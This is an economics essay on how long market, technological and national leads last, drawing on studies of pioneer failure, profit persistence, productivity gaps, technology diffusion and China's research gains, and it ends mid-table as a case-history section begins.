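Comparisons of surviving brands overstate the strength of pioneers because they leave out the pioneers that failed. Much of the earlier research used PIMS, a database in which companies described themselves, and 52% of them said they were among the pioneers of their market. To find the missing pioneers, Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead searched old articles and books, preferably ones written while a market was still young, for the first firm to sell each product.

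In the 36 product categories analysed most fully, 47% of the pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand. Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their market. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and Trommer's Red Letter was a light beer 14 years before Miller Lite. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer led for a median of five years.

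After this early change, leadership was much more stable. Golder and Tellis also studied the firms with the largest market share during each category's early growth. These firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, but only 8% of them failed, and more than half were still leading at the time of the study. Typically, the pioneer soon lost its place to a stronger follower, which then kept it for a long time. Studying only pioneers would therefore make leads seem much shorter than studying early leaders would.

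Technology seems to make it harder for pioneers to survive. In durable goods, such as video recorders and dishwashers, 67% of pioneers failed, compared with 28% in goods such as detergent and soft drinks. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change. The trend over time is less clear. Pioneers of categories that began after the war had failed slightly less often than earlier ones, 44% against 50%, but they had also had fewer years to fail. The sample has too few categories to show much about whether leads have become shorter.

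Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of Golder and Tellis's classifications. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower because 3M had sold a copying machine nine years earlier, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard Xerox as the pioneer of copying onto plain paper. The narrower definition is probably better for identifying who had a technological lead, because Xerox's machine could do something that 3M's could not. Under that definition, when a pioneer seems to lose its lead, a different firm may instead have started a new one.

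### Measuring how long high profits last

A firm can keep its market share without making much money from it. In a 2003 study, Boulding and Christen found that pioneers in the PIMS data were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, the pioneers seem to have kept their larger market share while higher costs used up the profit.

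Economists usually study this with a firm's return on assets, which is its yearly profit as a percentage of what it owns. High returns attract competitors, so they should drift back toward the average. The standard test, which Dennis Mueller used in work published in 1986, estimates how much of this year's difference from the average remains next year:

difference this year = λ · (difference last year) + chance

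McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as It Ever Was*, estimated that λ, the share of a business's above-average profit that remains a year later, was 0.67 for American businesses between 1979 and 1997. A business that earned 10 percentage points more than average could therefore expect to be 6.7 points above average the next year.

It is tempting to conclude that advantages lose a third of their value every year. But λ would also be 0.67 if two-thirds of the variation in profits came from permanent differences between businesses and the rest was luck that lasted a single year. The two possibilities look the same after one year and completely different after ten:

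| Expected points above average | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every advantage fades by a third a year | 10 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Permanent differences plus one-year luck | 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. McNamara and colleagues divided the variation in returns over four-year periods into stable and unstable parts, and the stable part was about 64% to 71% of the total in each period. This suggests that much of the apparent fading of high profits is temporary good luck ending, though four years is too short to show that the remaining differences are permanent.

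In 2002, Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli examined 25 years of data on 6,772 firms in 40 industries. They sorted the firms in each industry into layers with clearly different results over several years, then counted how long firms stayed in the top layer. Few firms ever reached it, and very few stayed there for long.

This method is closer to the everyday idea of a lead because it follows the best firms in each industry, not the average one. A firm whose advantage falls from 10 points to 5 may still be in the top layer, although under Mueller's test it would have lost half its advantage. However, if profits vary more from year to year, fewer firms stand out clearly enough to be placed in the top layer, even if their underlying advantages last as long as before.

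### Have advantages become shorter-lived?

The claim that competitive advantages have become shorter-lived across the economy is known as "hypercompetition," after a 1994 book by the management scholar Richard D'Aveni. He argued that shorter product cycles, deregulation and global trade meant firms could no longer rely on one advantage for long.

McNamara and colleagues use an example to show why faster technological change should make profits less stable unless managers become much better at choosing technologies. Suppose 100 businesses each have to choose a new technology every five years, and 80% of choices leave a business performing as well as before. After ten years and two choices, 64 of them will have had stable results. If they choose every year instead, only about 11 will.

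In *Schumpeter's ghost*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2005) studied two large samples of firms and found that a competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain over time. The change extended beyond high technology and manufacturing. They also found that firms that stayed on top increasingly did so through a series of advantages rather than a single lasting one. Samsung's long dominance of memory chips fits this pattern.

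McNamara and colleagues disagreed, based on 114,191 yearly results from individual lines of business at listed American companies between 1978 and 1997. The stable part of the variation in returns fell from 71% in 1978–81 to 64% in 1985–88, then recovered to about 68% in the 1990s. High profits faded fastest in the mid- to late 1980s, when the share of businesses leaving their industry each year reached about 15%, up from 6% in 1978, before dropping back. λ showed no trend over the whole period, and the estimates leave room for a total change of less than 0.02 in either direction.

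Data ending in 1988 would have shown a decade of growing instability, and McNamara and colleagues point out that much of the early work on hypercompetition used data that ended in the 1980s or early 1990s. They suspect that deregulation and freer trade caused a temporary upheaval. They also suspect that people tend to find their own time unusually turbulent, and quote management writers who were already warning about accelerating change in the 1930s.

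Their own figures leave some room for doubt. The recovery in the 1990s came mainly from lasting differences between parent companies, which rose from nothing to 20% of the variation. Advantages specific to a line of business, which most resemble a technological lead, fell from 61% to 41% in the late 1980s and had recovered only to 45% by the end. This would fit with Wiggins and Ruefli's finding if good companies were replacing one advantage with another. But the companies in the sample averaged fewer than two lines of business each, which makes it hard to separate the parent's contribution from the business's. The share of businesses leaving their industry was also back at 15% in the last year measured.

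### Why the studies disagree

*The search for hypercompetition* (Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer, 2020) counted six earlier statistical tests of whether competition had intensified over time, three of which found that it had. One of those three, by Thomas and D'Aveni (2009), found that the performance of American manufacturers became more volatile between 1950 and 2002. That period is more than twice as long as the one McNamara and colleagues studied, 1978 to 1997, and starts in the calmer decades after the war. It is quite possible that advantages were less secure in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s but did not become any less secure between 1978 and 1997.

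The choice of measure may matter just as much. McNamara and colleagues tested whether the average business's profits faded faster, while Wiggins and Ruefli tested whether the best firms lost their place sooner. If only the leaders became less secure, λ would hardly change, because they are a small part of the sample. The greater volatility that Thomas and D'Aveni found could also have made it harder for firms to stay in the top layer without shortening their average advantage. For judging technological leaders, Wiggins and Ruefli's result probably deserves more weight because it tracks the best firms, but less because volatility may have affected it.

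Wiggins and Ruefli studied whole firms, while McNamara and colleagues studied lines of business. A firm can sell a declining business and buy a better one, so its overall profits may last longer than any of the advantages that produced them.

Business closures are a problem for all of these studies because researchers need results from two consecutive years to calculate λ. A business that collapses and closes drops out of the data just when it has lost its advantage. If failures become more common, λ can stay the same even though leads have become less secure. Studies of whether profits last therefore also need to test whether businesses survive.

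All six earlier tests were published by 2010, so none covers later years. Lindskov and colleagues repeated much of McNamara and colleagues' analysis on 266 listed companies in Denmark from 1980 to 2017. Returns faded faster than in the American data, with λ at about 0.57, but no faster at the end of the period than at the beginning. Volatility within industries rose in the 1980s and then fluctuated.

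A company's chance of staying in the sample from one year to the next did fall, by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Lindskov and colleagues call this a small decrease, but it adds up to around seven points over the whole period. No more than 4% of companies disappeared in any year of the 1980s, compared with 14% in 1999, the peak year. More than 60% of all departures were in finance, insurance and property, where crises and new regulations forced some banks to close or merge, but survival also fell when the researchers left that sector out. They could not separate mergers from failures, so some departures may not mean that a company lost its lead, as when a competitor bought it at a high price.

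The Danish sample, with roughly 120 companies a year, is also too small to show much about the most recent years. Lindskov and colleagues removed any company with fewer than six years of results, which excludes some of the shortest-lived companies. A test for a steady trend over 37 years could easily miss a change that began around 2010. The evidence that profit advantages have generally become shorter is mixed for the years up to about 2000 and limited after that.

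Profits are an imperfect measure of technological leadership, even when the records are accurate. A firm can earn high returns for decades because of a famous brand or a regulation that keeps competitors out, while a technological leader can earn low returns because it spends heavily on research or cuts prices to win customers. Companies also generally record research as a yearly expense rather than an asset, so a firm living off old discoveries can look more profitable than one paying for new ones.

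Colour television shows that a long lead in market share doesn't guarantee high profits. RCA was the first to sell colour sets, in 1954, and according to Golder and Tellis it still had the largest market share more than three decades later. By then General Electric had acquired the business and sold it to Thomson, a French company, because it wasn't profitable enough.

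## Productivity and patent data on whether followers still catch up

A firm like RCA can lead for decades and earn little, so economists often use productivity instead of profit to judge whether followers are catching up. Productivity data also provide the main evidence against hypercompetition. Since about 2000, the most productive firms have pulled further ahead of the rest, and large firms have become less likely to lose their place at the top of their industry.

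### How economists measure a firm's productivity

The simplest measure is labour productivity, which is value added per worker. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it paid for materials and other supplies. A firm with sales of $10 million, supplies costing $4 million and 50 workers has a labour productivity of $120,000. But it could raise that figure by buying more machines, without using any better methods. Economists therefore also estimate multi-factor productivity (MFP), the output left over after they account for both workers and capital:

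log MFP = log(value added) − α · log(workers) − β · log(capital)

Here α and β measure how much output usually rises with each input in that industry.

Both measures mix efficiency with price because researchers rarely know how many units a firm sold. Instead, they use its revenue, adjusted for average prices in the industry. If the firm above raised its prices by 10% and lost no customers, its value added would rise from $6 million to $7 million. Its measured productivity would rise by 17%, even though it produced no more than before.

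### The gap between frontier firms and the rest

The best-known studies come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Frontier Firms, Technology Diffusion and Public Policy* (2015), Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive firms in each broad industry with the rest. The OECD's *The Future of Productivity* (2015) gives their main result for manufacturing, which is that labour productivity in the 2000s grew by 3.5% a year at the 100 most productive firms in each industry and by 0.5% at other firms.

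Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), in *The Best versus the Rest*, used a broader definition. A "frontier firm" was now one of the top 5% in its industry across 24 countries, which comes to about 80 firms in a typical industry. They left out firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer. The OECD study found these average yearly growth rates in labour productivity between 2001 and 2013:

| | Frontier firms | Other firms |
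|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% |

At these rates, the ratio of frontier firms' productivity to other firms' grew by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services. About three-quarters of this increase had happened by 2007. Until then, productivity grew by 4% to 5% a year at frontier firms and by about 1% at the others. From 2008, it grew by only about 1% a year at frontier firms and hardly at all at the others.

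Services face less foreign competition than manufacturing and often more regulation, which may explain why their gap widened more. Andrews and colleagues estimated that it would have grown by up to 50% less if governments had opened retail and professional services to competition as quickly as they opened telecommunications. If so, policy partly determines how quickly technology spreads.

Extra machinery doesn't explain the gap in manufacturing, because capital per worker grew slightly faster at non-frontier firms. Andrews and colleagues also checked whether frontier firms were just charging more. They estimated each firm's markup (its price relative to the cost of making one more unit) and removed it from measured productivity. This made little difference in manufacturing, and rising markups accounted for less than a third of the widening gap in services.

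Intangible capital is harder to deal with because company accounts leave out much of what firms spend on training, brands, better organisation and some kinds of research. If frontier firms spend more on these things, part of their apparent efficiency is the return on this uncounted investment. The gap would still be real, but followers could build the missing capital with enough money and time. Publishing the leader's methods would not be enough to close the gap.

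### How much slower catch-up has become

Andrews and colleagues also estimated something close to the diffusion rate d in the catch-up equation. Firms that were further behind still grew faster, but this effect shrank by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the end of their data, mostly before 2007. A 30% fall in d makes the long-run gap 43% larger, so a follower that would have settled six months behind the leader would settle about eight and a half months behind.

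Firms usually recover the year after a bad one, and the estimate wrongly counts this as catching up. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) studied the least productive firms in 13 countries between 1995 and 2014. These firms did catch up, but more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. The difference was greatest in countries where workers' skills matched their jobs poorly or firms had trouble raising money. This resembles Benhabib and Spiegel's finding that a follower country needed enough schooling to use the technology it saw elsewhere.

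The growth rates in the table don't track a fixed set of companies, because the list of frontier firms is redrawn every year. In services, only 33% of the frontier firms of 2001–03 had been on the list two years earlier. By 2011–13, that share had risen to 43%, so firms were keeping their places more often, though more than half were still recent arrivals.

The top 5% of firms in each year can also pull ahead without any firm having a lasting lead. If firms' productivity becomes more erratic, each year's top 5% will look better even though different firms are having the good years. Andrews and colleagues still found the top group pulling ahead when they averaged productivity over three years, so brief luck is probably not the main explanation.

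A bigger limitation for studying leads is that the "other firms" are everyone outside the top 5%, including many ordinary businesses that have never tried to reach the world frontier. The gap between these firms and the best ones could widen even while the second-best firm, which is usually the one that threatens a leader, stays close behind the best.

### Later data

The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* extends the comparison to 2020 and still shows a widening gap in labour productivity. The OECD's *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (2024) reports on research which found that the economy tended to grow faster in the years after the most productive firms pulled away from the rest, and more slowly after the least productive firms fell further behind. So a widening gap at the top may mostly reflect successful innovation,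 while a widening gap at the bottom may mostly reflect a failure of diffusion.

The newest American study, *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026), examined why growth in manufacturing labour productivity fell from about 3.5% a year in 1987–2007 to nearly zero in 2010–2022. It used data on listed companies and defined leaders as the top 10% of firms in each industry, ranked by employees, sales or productivity. When firms were ranked by employees or sales, productivity growth slowed for leaders and followers alike. When they were ranked by productivity, the leaders' productivity kept growing while the followers' stagnated, much as in the OECD data. But the most productive firms were fairly small, and the group's membership changed often. The large companies that dominate American manufacturing were not, on the whole, getting further ahead in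 productivity.

Lashkari and Pearce think research has become less effective. Firms were spending more on it, but the estimated effect of that spending on an industry's later productivity is a third to a half smaller when the years after 2006 are included. If new ideas are harder to find, large firms may be keeping their places partly because challengers have fewer new technologies they could use to overtake them.

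### Fewer industry leaders lose their place

In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) calculated the chance that one of the four firms with the largest sales in each American industry would fall out of the top four within four years. According to a Boston University summary of their research, this displacement became more common for several decades after 1970 and has become much less common since 2000. Michel, describing the same work, notes that lower-ranked firms also became less likely to jump into the top four, and that turnover among the 100 largest firms followed a similar pattern.

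This turning point may settle part of the argument about hypercompetition. Researchers who found that advantages were becoming shorter-lived mostly used data from before the early 2000s, when displacement was rising. They may have been right about those years but wrong to expect the trend to continue.

Bessen and colleagues link the change to software that large firms develop for their own use. A big retailer's rivals can buy the same lorries and shelves, but not the system that predicts what each shop will sell next week. In *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, Bessen (2021) put American firms' spending on such software at $234 billion in 2019, nearly as much as they invested in non-IT industrial equipment. He added that only about 4% of software developers work in Big Tech industries, so the effect should extend well beyond companies like Google.

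Leaders that invested more in software and other intangibles kept their places longer. In Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to*, Bessen said that these investments reduce the top firms' risk of disruption. The statistical result is a little weaker than that claim, because a well-run company might both invest more and keep its lead longer without one causing the other.

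New firms also seem to grow more slowly. Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, reports that the median time between a startup's founding and its first seed investment rose from 0.9 years in 2006 to 2.5 years in 2020. Some of this increase could come from a change in what investors call a seed round.

### Slower diffusion as a common cause

After about 1980, sales in the American economy also became more concentrated in large firms, markups rose, fewer new firms started up, and workers received a smaller share of national income. Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, argue that the main cause of all these trends is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leaders to followers.

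Suppose a leader can make a product for $60 and its only rival can make it for $90. The leader can charge just under $90 and keep the whole market, a markup of nearly 50%. If the rival learns enough to cut its cost to $66, the leader must charge less than that, and its markup falls below 10%. Slower learning therefore means higher markups, larger profits and a smaller share of income for workers. The gap between firms also affects how much they invest in research. Two firms that are nearly level both spend heavily, because a small improvement would win the market. If the leader is far ahead, the follower sees little chance of catching up and cuts its spending, new firms stay out, and the leader has less pressure to innovate.

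Akcigit and Ates built a model economy out of many such contests and set it to match the United States around 1980. They then changed one factor at a time, including taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, interest rates and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Only slower diffusion moved every trend in the direction seen in the real economy. Next they let taxes, subsidies, entry costs and diffusion change together so that the model followed the real economy, then held each of the four at its old level in turn to see how much of each trend disappeared. Slower diffusion accounted for about half of the fall in new firms, 84% of the rise in markups and 96% of the rise in concentration.

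Those percentages are shares of the changes inside the model. Nobody has measured the economy's diffusion rate. Akcigit and Ates infer that it fell because a fall makes their model fit the data, and the percentages compare it with only three other causes. Other models can differ on the details. *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, which simulates many individual firms, produces the same trends only when imitation of rivals' technology and adoption of new equipment slow down together.

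Akcigit and Ates also looked at American patents for signs of slower diffusion. Since the 1980s, the 1% of patenting firms with the most patents have filed a growing share of new applications, while the share from firms patenting for the first time has shrunk. The biggest patent holders have also bought more of the patents that changed hands, rising from 30% in the 1980s to 55% by 2010. Akcigit and Ates suggest that leaders may be collecting patents to stop others from using their technology.

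This evidence shows who owns patents but doesn't establish that followers learn less. Mansfield found that patents usually did little to hold back imitators, though his data predate the surge in patent buying. The productivity gap also widened most in services, where patents generally matter less than in manufacturing. Leaders' software may explain the gap in services better. Because followers can't see or copy that software, its effect would count as slower diffusion in the model.

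EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) repeated the patent argument for policymakers, using newer data on patents and inventors. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) responded that the report's theoretical model was flawed and that innovation needs firms of every size.

Researchers can also use patents to study displacement. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology each company describes in its annual report with other firms' patented inventions. Companies more exposed to rivals' inventions later lost profits, revenue and employees. Evidently, a leader's size doesn't fully protect it from other firms' new technology.

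### Superstar firms and a century of concentration

David Autor and colleagues argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that large firms could take over an industry even if knowledge spread as fast as ever. When customers can easily compare sellers across a country or the world, a slightly better firm can win most of the sales. They found that between 1982 and 2012 the top four firms' share of sales rose from about 38% to 43% in the average American manufacturing industry, and from about 15% to 30% in retail. Concentration rose more in industries with faster technological progress. On this account, a firm's lead in sales may grow even when its technological lead has hardly changed.

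The OECD study found that industries with widening gaps had significantly weaker productivity growth overall. If superstars were the whole explanation, these industries should have had faster growth, because the best firms were taking over. This suggests that slower diffusion is at least part of the cause.

Concentration has also been rising for far longer than any of these explanations can account for. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax records to show that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and trade afterwards. The paper links it to industries' growing use of technology, which favours large-scale production. Concentration is a poor guide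 to how long leaders last, because it rose both between 1970 and 2000, when displacement increased, and after 2000, when displacement fell.

National figures can also hide what happens locally. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that many American industries had become more concentrated nationally but less concentrated in the average local market. When a national chain opens a shop in a small town, it gains national market share and gives the town's existing shop a competitor. The difference between national and local concentration matters a lot for restaurants and very little for products sold worldwide, such as aircraft or AI models.

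The decline in new firms may have ended, at least for a while. Business registrations surged in many countries in 2021, but the OECD found that they slowed or fell in many places in 2022 and the first half of 2023. The rise lasted longer in the United States, where applications to start a business grew from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.5 million in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. Most new businesses never threaten an industry leader, and those that do usually need years, so it's too early for studies of displacement to reflect this increase.

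### Faster copying and longer leadership

Agarwal and Gort found that rivals arrive much sooner than they did a century ago, while Bessen and colleagues found that leaders now keep their positions longer. Agarwal and Gort's sample of products ends in 1986, and the displacement of leaders began to fall only around 2000, so copying may have slowed since. But both findings could also hold at the same time, because a rival can copy a product without being able to copy the organisation that made it.

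Suppose a leader used to launch a new product every five years, and rivals needed four years to copy each one. For the last year of every cycle, the leader had nothing that its rivals lacked. If rivals now need only two years but the leader launches a product every year, rivals copy twice as fast, yet the leader always has two products they lack. To catch up, they would need to match its staff, its software and its tacit knowledge of how to develop the next product, which takes longer than reverse-engineering the latest one. Wiggins and Ruefli's finding that successful firms increasingly rely on a series of advantages fits this pattern, as does the lasting American lead in AI over Chinese developers who are only months behind.

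## Adoption and trade statistics on how fast countries lose their advantages

Countries show much the same split as firms. New technologies used to take generations to spread around the world and now often take a few years. But in the best trade data, which end in 2007, countries were not losing their strongest industries any faster than in earlier decades.

### How long technologies take to arrive

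Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner.

The method infers the date of arrival from the way use grew afterwards. In simplified form:

log of use = height + trend × year + b · log(years since arrival)

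The use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives in a country and more slowly later. A country where the number of telephones is still growing fast therefore probably got them recently.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies and 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Their average lag was 41 years, with a huge range:

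| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

These lags are measured from the date of invention, so they overstate how far followers trail the leader. Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades hardly any country, including the United States, generated much electricity from solar cells. The difference between the lags of rich and developing countries is a better guide to the length of a lead. The trends that Fink and colleagues fitted imply that a technology invented in 1880 typically took 26 years to reach an advanced economy and 45 to reach a developing one. For a technology invented in 1980, both lags are about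 13 years.

Limits in the data may explain part of the decline. 4G is so new that nobody could yet have observed a lag of 20 years. Fink and colleagues also discarded 43% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, including 87 of the 110 for 2G networks. But older data show a similar trend. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

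All of this concerns the use of a technology, and a country can use one without being able to make it. A government can have a 4G network within two years by buying the equipment abroad. Generative AI spread even faster. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. The new users abroad had not learned to build such systems, so America's lead in making them was no shorter than before.

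### Why arrival can converge while use diverges

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. In the equation above, later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and less intensive use lowers it. For 25 major technologies, Comin and Mestieri found that arrival dates in poor countries had converged with those in rich countries, but intensity of use had diverged.

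The newer estimates by Fink and colleagues show that a technology can reach countries sooner and still leave a wider gap in use. Spinning machinery took 117 years to arrive, but the average country then used it about 86% as intensively as the advanced economies did. The internet took six years to arrive, but the average country uses it about 44% as intensively. A country has the internet once a university and a few offices are connected, but to use it as much as a rich country does, it also needs cables, computers, reliable electricity and people with the right skills.

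Comin and Mestieri concluded that the late arrival of new technologies explains a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and that less intensive use of them explains the gap's growth in the twentieth. Late arrival was especially harmful during the Industrial Revolution, when growth sped up in the leading countries. A country that received each new technology a century late could expect to wait about a century for its own growth to speed up. This handicap shrank as arrival lags shortened, but by then poor countries were getting less out of each technology.

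In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri attributed 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these two changes. That share depends on their model of growth. It is hard to tell how much of the weak use of technology was a cause of poverty rather than a result of it.

Fink and colleagues found that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented after 1990. This is weak evidence of a new trend, because the only such technologies in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that 4G intensity is 35% higher in developing economies than in advanced ones. Coverage can't exceed 100% of the population, so this figure probably reflects how the method adjusts for income.

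Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in nearly the same order from one technology to the next. A country's lead in using one technology shrinks as other countries adopt it, but the same country tends to lead again with the next. If Ding is right that national power depends on how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies, the kind of lead that gives a country power has been very persistent.

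### Turnover among a country's best industries

Trade data are more informative about which countries can *make* things. A country has a comparative advantage in an industry if, relative to everything else it makes, it is better at that industry than other countries are.

*The Dynamics of Comparative Advantage* (Hanson, Lind and Muendler, 2018) measures how fast countries lose their export advantages across 133 industries in 90 countries from 1962 to 2007. A country's exports partly reflect its location and its neighbours' wealth, so the paper estimates how much of the trade between each pair of countries was explained by distance, shared languages, trade agreements and the buyer's demand, and treats the rest as the seller's export capability.

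On average, 60% of the industries in a country's top 5%, which is about seven out of 133, had not been there two decades earlier. Between 1987 and 2007, 68 of the 90 countries changed their best industry. China's went from fireworks to telecommunications equipment, and Poland's from barley to furniture. Most new entrants to the top 5% had already been fairly strong, and only about 12% of top industries had been in the bottom three-fifths 20 years before.

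Hanson and colleagues also estimated that a typical industry loses 34.9% of its comparative advantage in ten years, so 65.1% is left. The half-life, the time it takes to lose half, follows from this:

half-life = 10 × log(0.5) / log(0.651) ≈ 16 years

The other two measures of export strength show a loss of 32% and 30% per decade, or a half-life of 18 or 19 years. For developing countries, the main measure gives a half-life of between 11 and 12 years. Since the measure is logarithmic, losing half of a sixteenfold advantage leaves a fourfold one, which may still be enough to dominate a market.

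As with the fading of high profits, some of this decay may come from temporary luck or errors in the data. Hanson and colleagues compared years a decade apart partly to reduce this problem, but their estimated half-life is probably still somewhat too short.

Hanson and colleagues found that the spread between countries' strong and weak industries stayed about the same for 40 years, because new advantages appeared as fast as old ones faded. Without those new advantages, countries would have become more alike. The researchers also simulated a 10% fall in the cost of selling China's five best exports of 1990. The average effect on China's total exports and wages was gone within about 15 years, because other industries had become more important by then. A tariff on a rival's best industries would presumably lose its effect in a similar way.

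In *The evolution of comparative advantage*, Levchenko and Zhang (2016) studied productivity directly in 72 countries over five decades. Productivity grew faster in industries where a country had started out relatively weak. They calculated that countries' exports would differ more from one another today if relative productivity had stayed as it was in the 1960s.

Levchenko and Zhang read this as convergence, whereas Hanson and colleagues argue that industries can move back toward the average without the differences between them shrinking. Both may be right about their own data. Levchenko and Zhang used broad manufacturing sectors, and countries could become more alike across these while still specialising in different products within them.

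Neither result shows that a country lost a technological lead in the industries where its comparative advantage faded. For example, a country can lose its comparative advantage in cars while its car makers stay 20% more productive than anyone else's, if its chip makers go from matching their foreign rivals to being 50% more productive.

### China's rise in research and industry

The biggest recent change in national standing has been in research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, counts how many of the most-cited 10% of papers each country publishes in a range of important technologies. ASPI (2024) reported that the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 but in seven in 2019–2023, while China went from three to 57. The latest edition covers 74 technologies, and The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026)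 reports that China led in 69 of them in 2021–2025, up from 66 a year earlier.

China has gained in industry as well, though less completely. In 2015 its government adopted a plan called Made in China 2025, with targets for ten advanced sectors. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that Chinese firms had taken market share from foreign firms in every targeted sector, and that China had almost stopped depending on imports for rail and power generation equipment. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff report for a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes to China nearly a quarter of the growth in world exports in the ten sectors between 2015 and 2023.

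But a country can gain a lot of market share without taking the lead. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged that China had achieved technological dominance in only three of the ten sectors (shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars), NBC Connecticut reported. CKGSB's *Made in China 2025* cites a Bloomberg assessment that China was a global leader in five of 13 technologies. These are judgements, and other experts would judge differently, but both proportions are far below 69 out of 74.

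According to Blaugher and colleagues, China tended to miss its goals where a few strong companies already dominated the world market, as in aircraft, new materials and integrated circuits. This fits the view that leads last longer where entry is expensive and much of the knowledge is tacit. It also means that the average half-life of a lead is a poor forecast for any one industry.

### What papers, patents and exports miss

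Research and production can diverge widely, as integrated circuits and AI show. ASPI lists advanced chip design and manufacturing among the fields where China had recently taken the lead in research, yet China fell short of its industrial targets for chips. In the latest edition, China took first place in three fields, including natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. But Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States.

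Companies keep much of their best work secret, and a country can produce highly cited papers without having the factories to put the ideas into practice. ASPI says its counts do not give a full picture of a country's current competitiveness, and offers them as a sign of what the country may be able to do later. Production may follow research after some years, but a country can also be much stronger in one than the other for decades, as the United States once was.

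Patent counts have some of the same problems. A simple count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a major one and leaves out inventions that firms keep secret. It can also rise if leaders collect patents to block their rivals.

Exports are a closer measure of what an industry can do, but they are counted by the country that ships a product, which may not be the country whose technology is in it. Foreign companies produce part of China's exports, so the move from fireworks to telecommunications equipment partly reflects those companies' technology. Conversely, goods that an American company makes in China for Chinese customers don't count as American exports. Export capability also depends on costs. A country whose wages rise faster than its productivity will export less, even if its technical ability hasn't declined.

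Hanson and colleagues' data cover only goods, so they would miss most sales of AI, which customers buy as a service over the internet. They would also miss a technology that a government bars its companies from selling abroad, although such a ban may be a sign that the lead is valuable.

### Whether national advantages fade faster than before

Trade data up to 2007 suggest that countries' top industries changed often and at a fairly steady pace. The share of a country's top industries that had also been on top 20 years earlier ranged from a low of 37% in 1997 to a high of 43% in 2002. When Hanson and colleagues repeated their analysis for 1984–2007 alone, most of the decay rates were similar to those for the full period since 1962. If faster communication and freer trade were making countries lose their advantages faster, some sign of it should have appeared by 2007.

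Technologies did spread to users faster, but followers seem to have taken about as long as before to learn to make products as good as the leader's. These findings are compatible because followers that buy the leader's product sooner give it more customers, and its advantage fades only when they can make something as good.

Research leadership has changed hands much faster since then. The United States lost at least 53 of its 60 leads in 16 years, a higher rate than Hanson and colleagues found among top export industries over 20 years. But all of these leads went to China, a very large country that was increasing its research spending for most of this period. This looks more like the rise of a single competitor than leads becoming shorter in general.

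China's new research leads have grown so far, which suggests that research leads have not become fragile everywhere. ASPI rates a technology as being at high risk of monopoly when the leading country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. The Strategist reports that the number of technologies in which China holds such a lead rose from 33 to 41 in one year.

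## Case histories of leads that vanished and leads that lasted

China leads in research on most of the technologies that ASPI tracks, yet its new airliner flies on foreign engines and its most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines. Trade averages can't explain why some advantages are so much harder to take away than others. Six well-known leads offer some clues:

| Lead | How long it lasted | Main protection | How followers caught up, or why they haven't |
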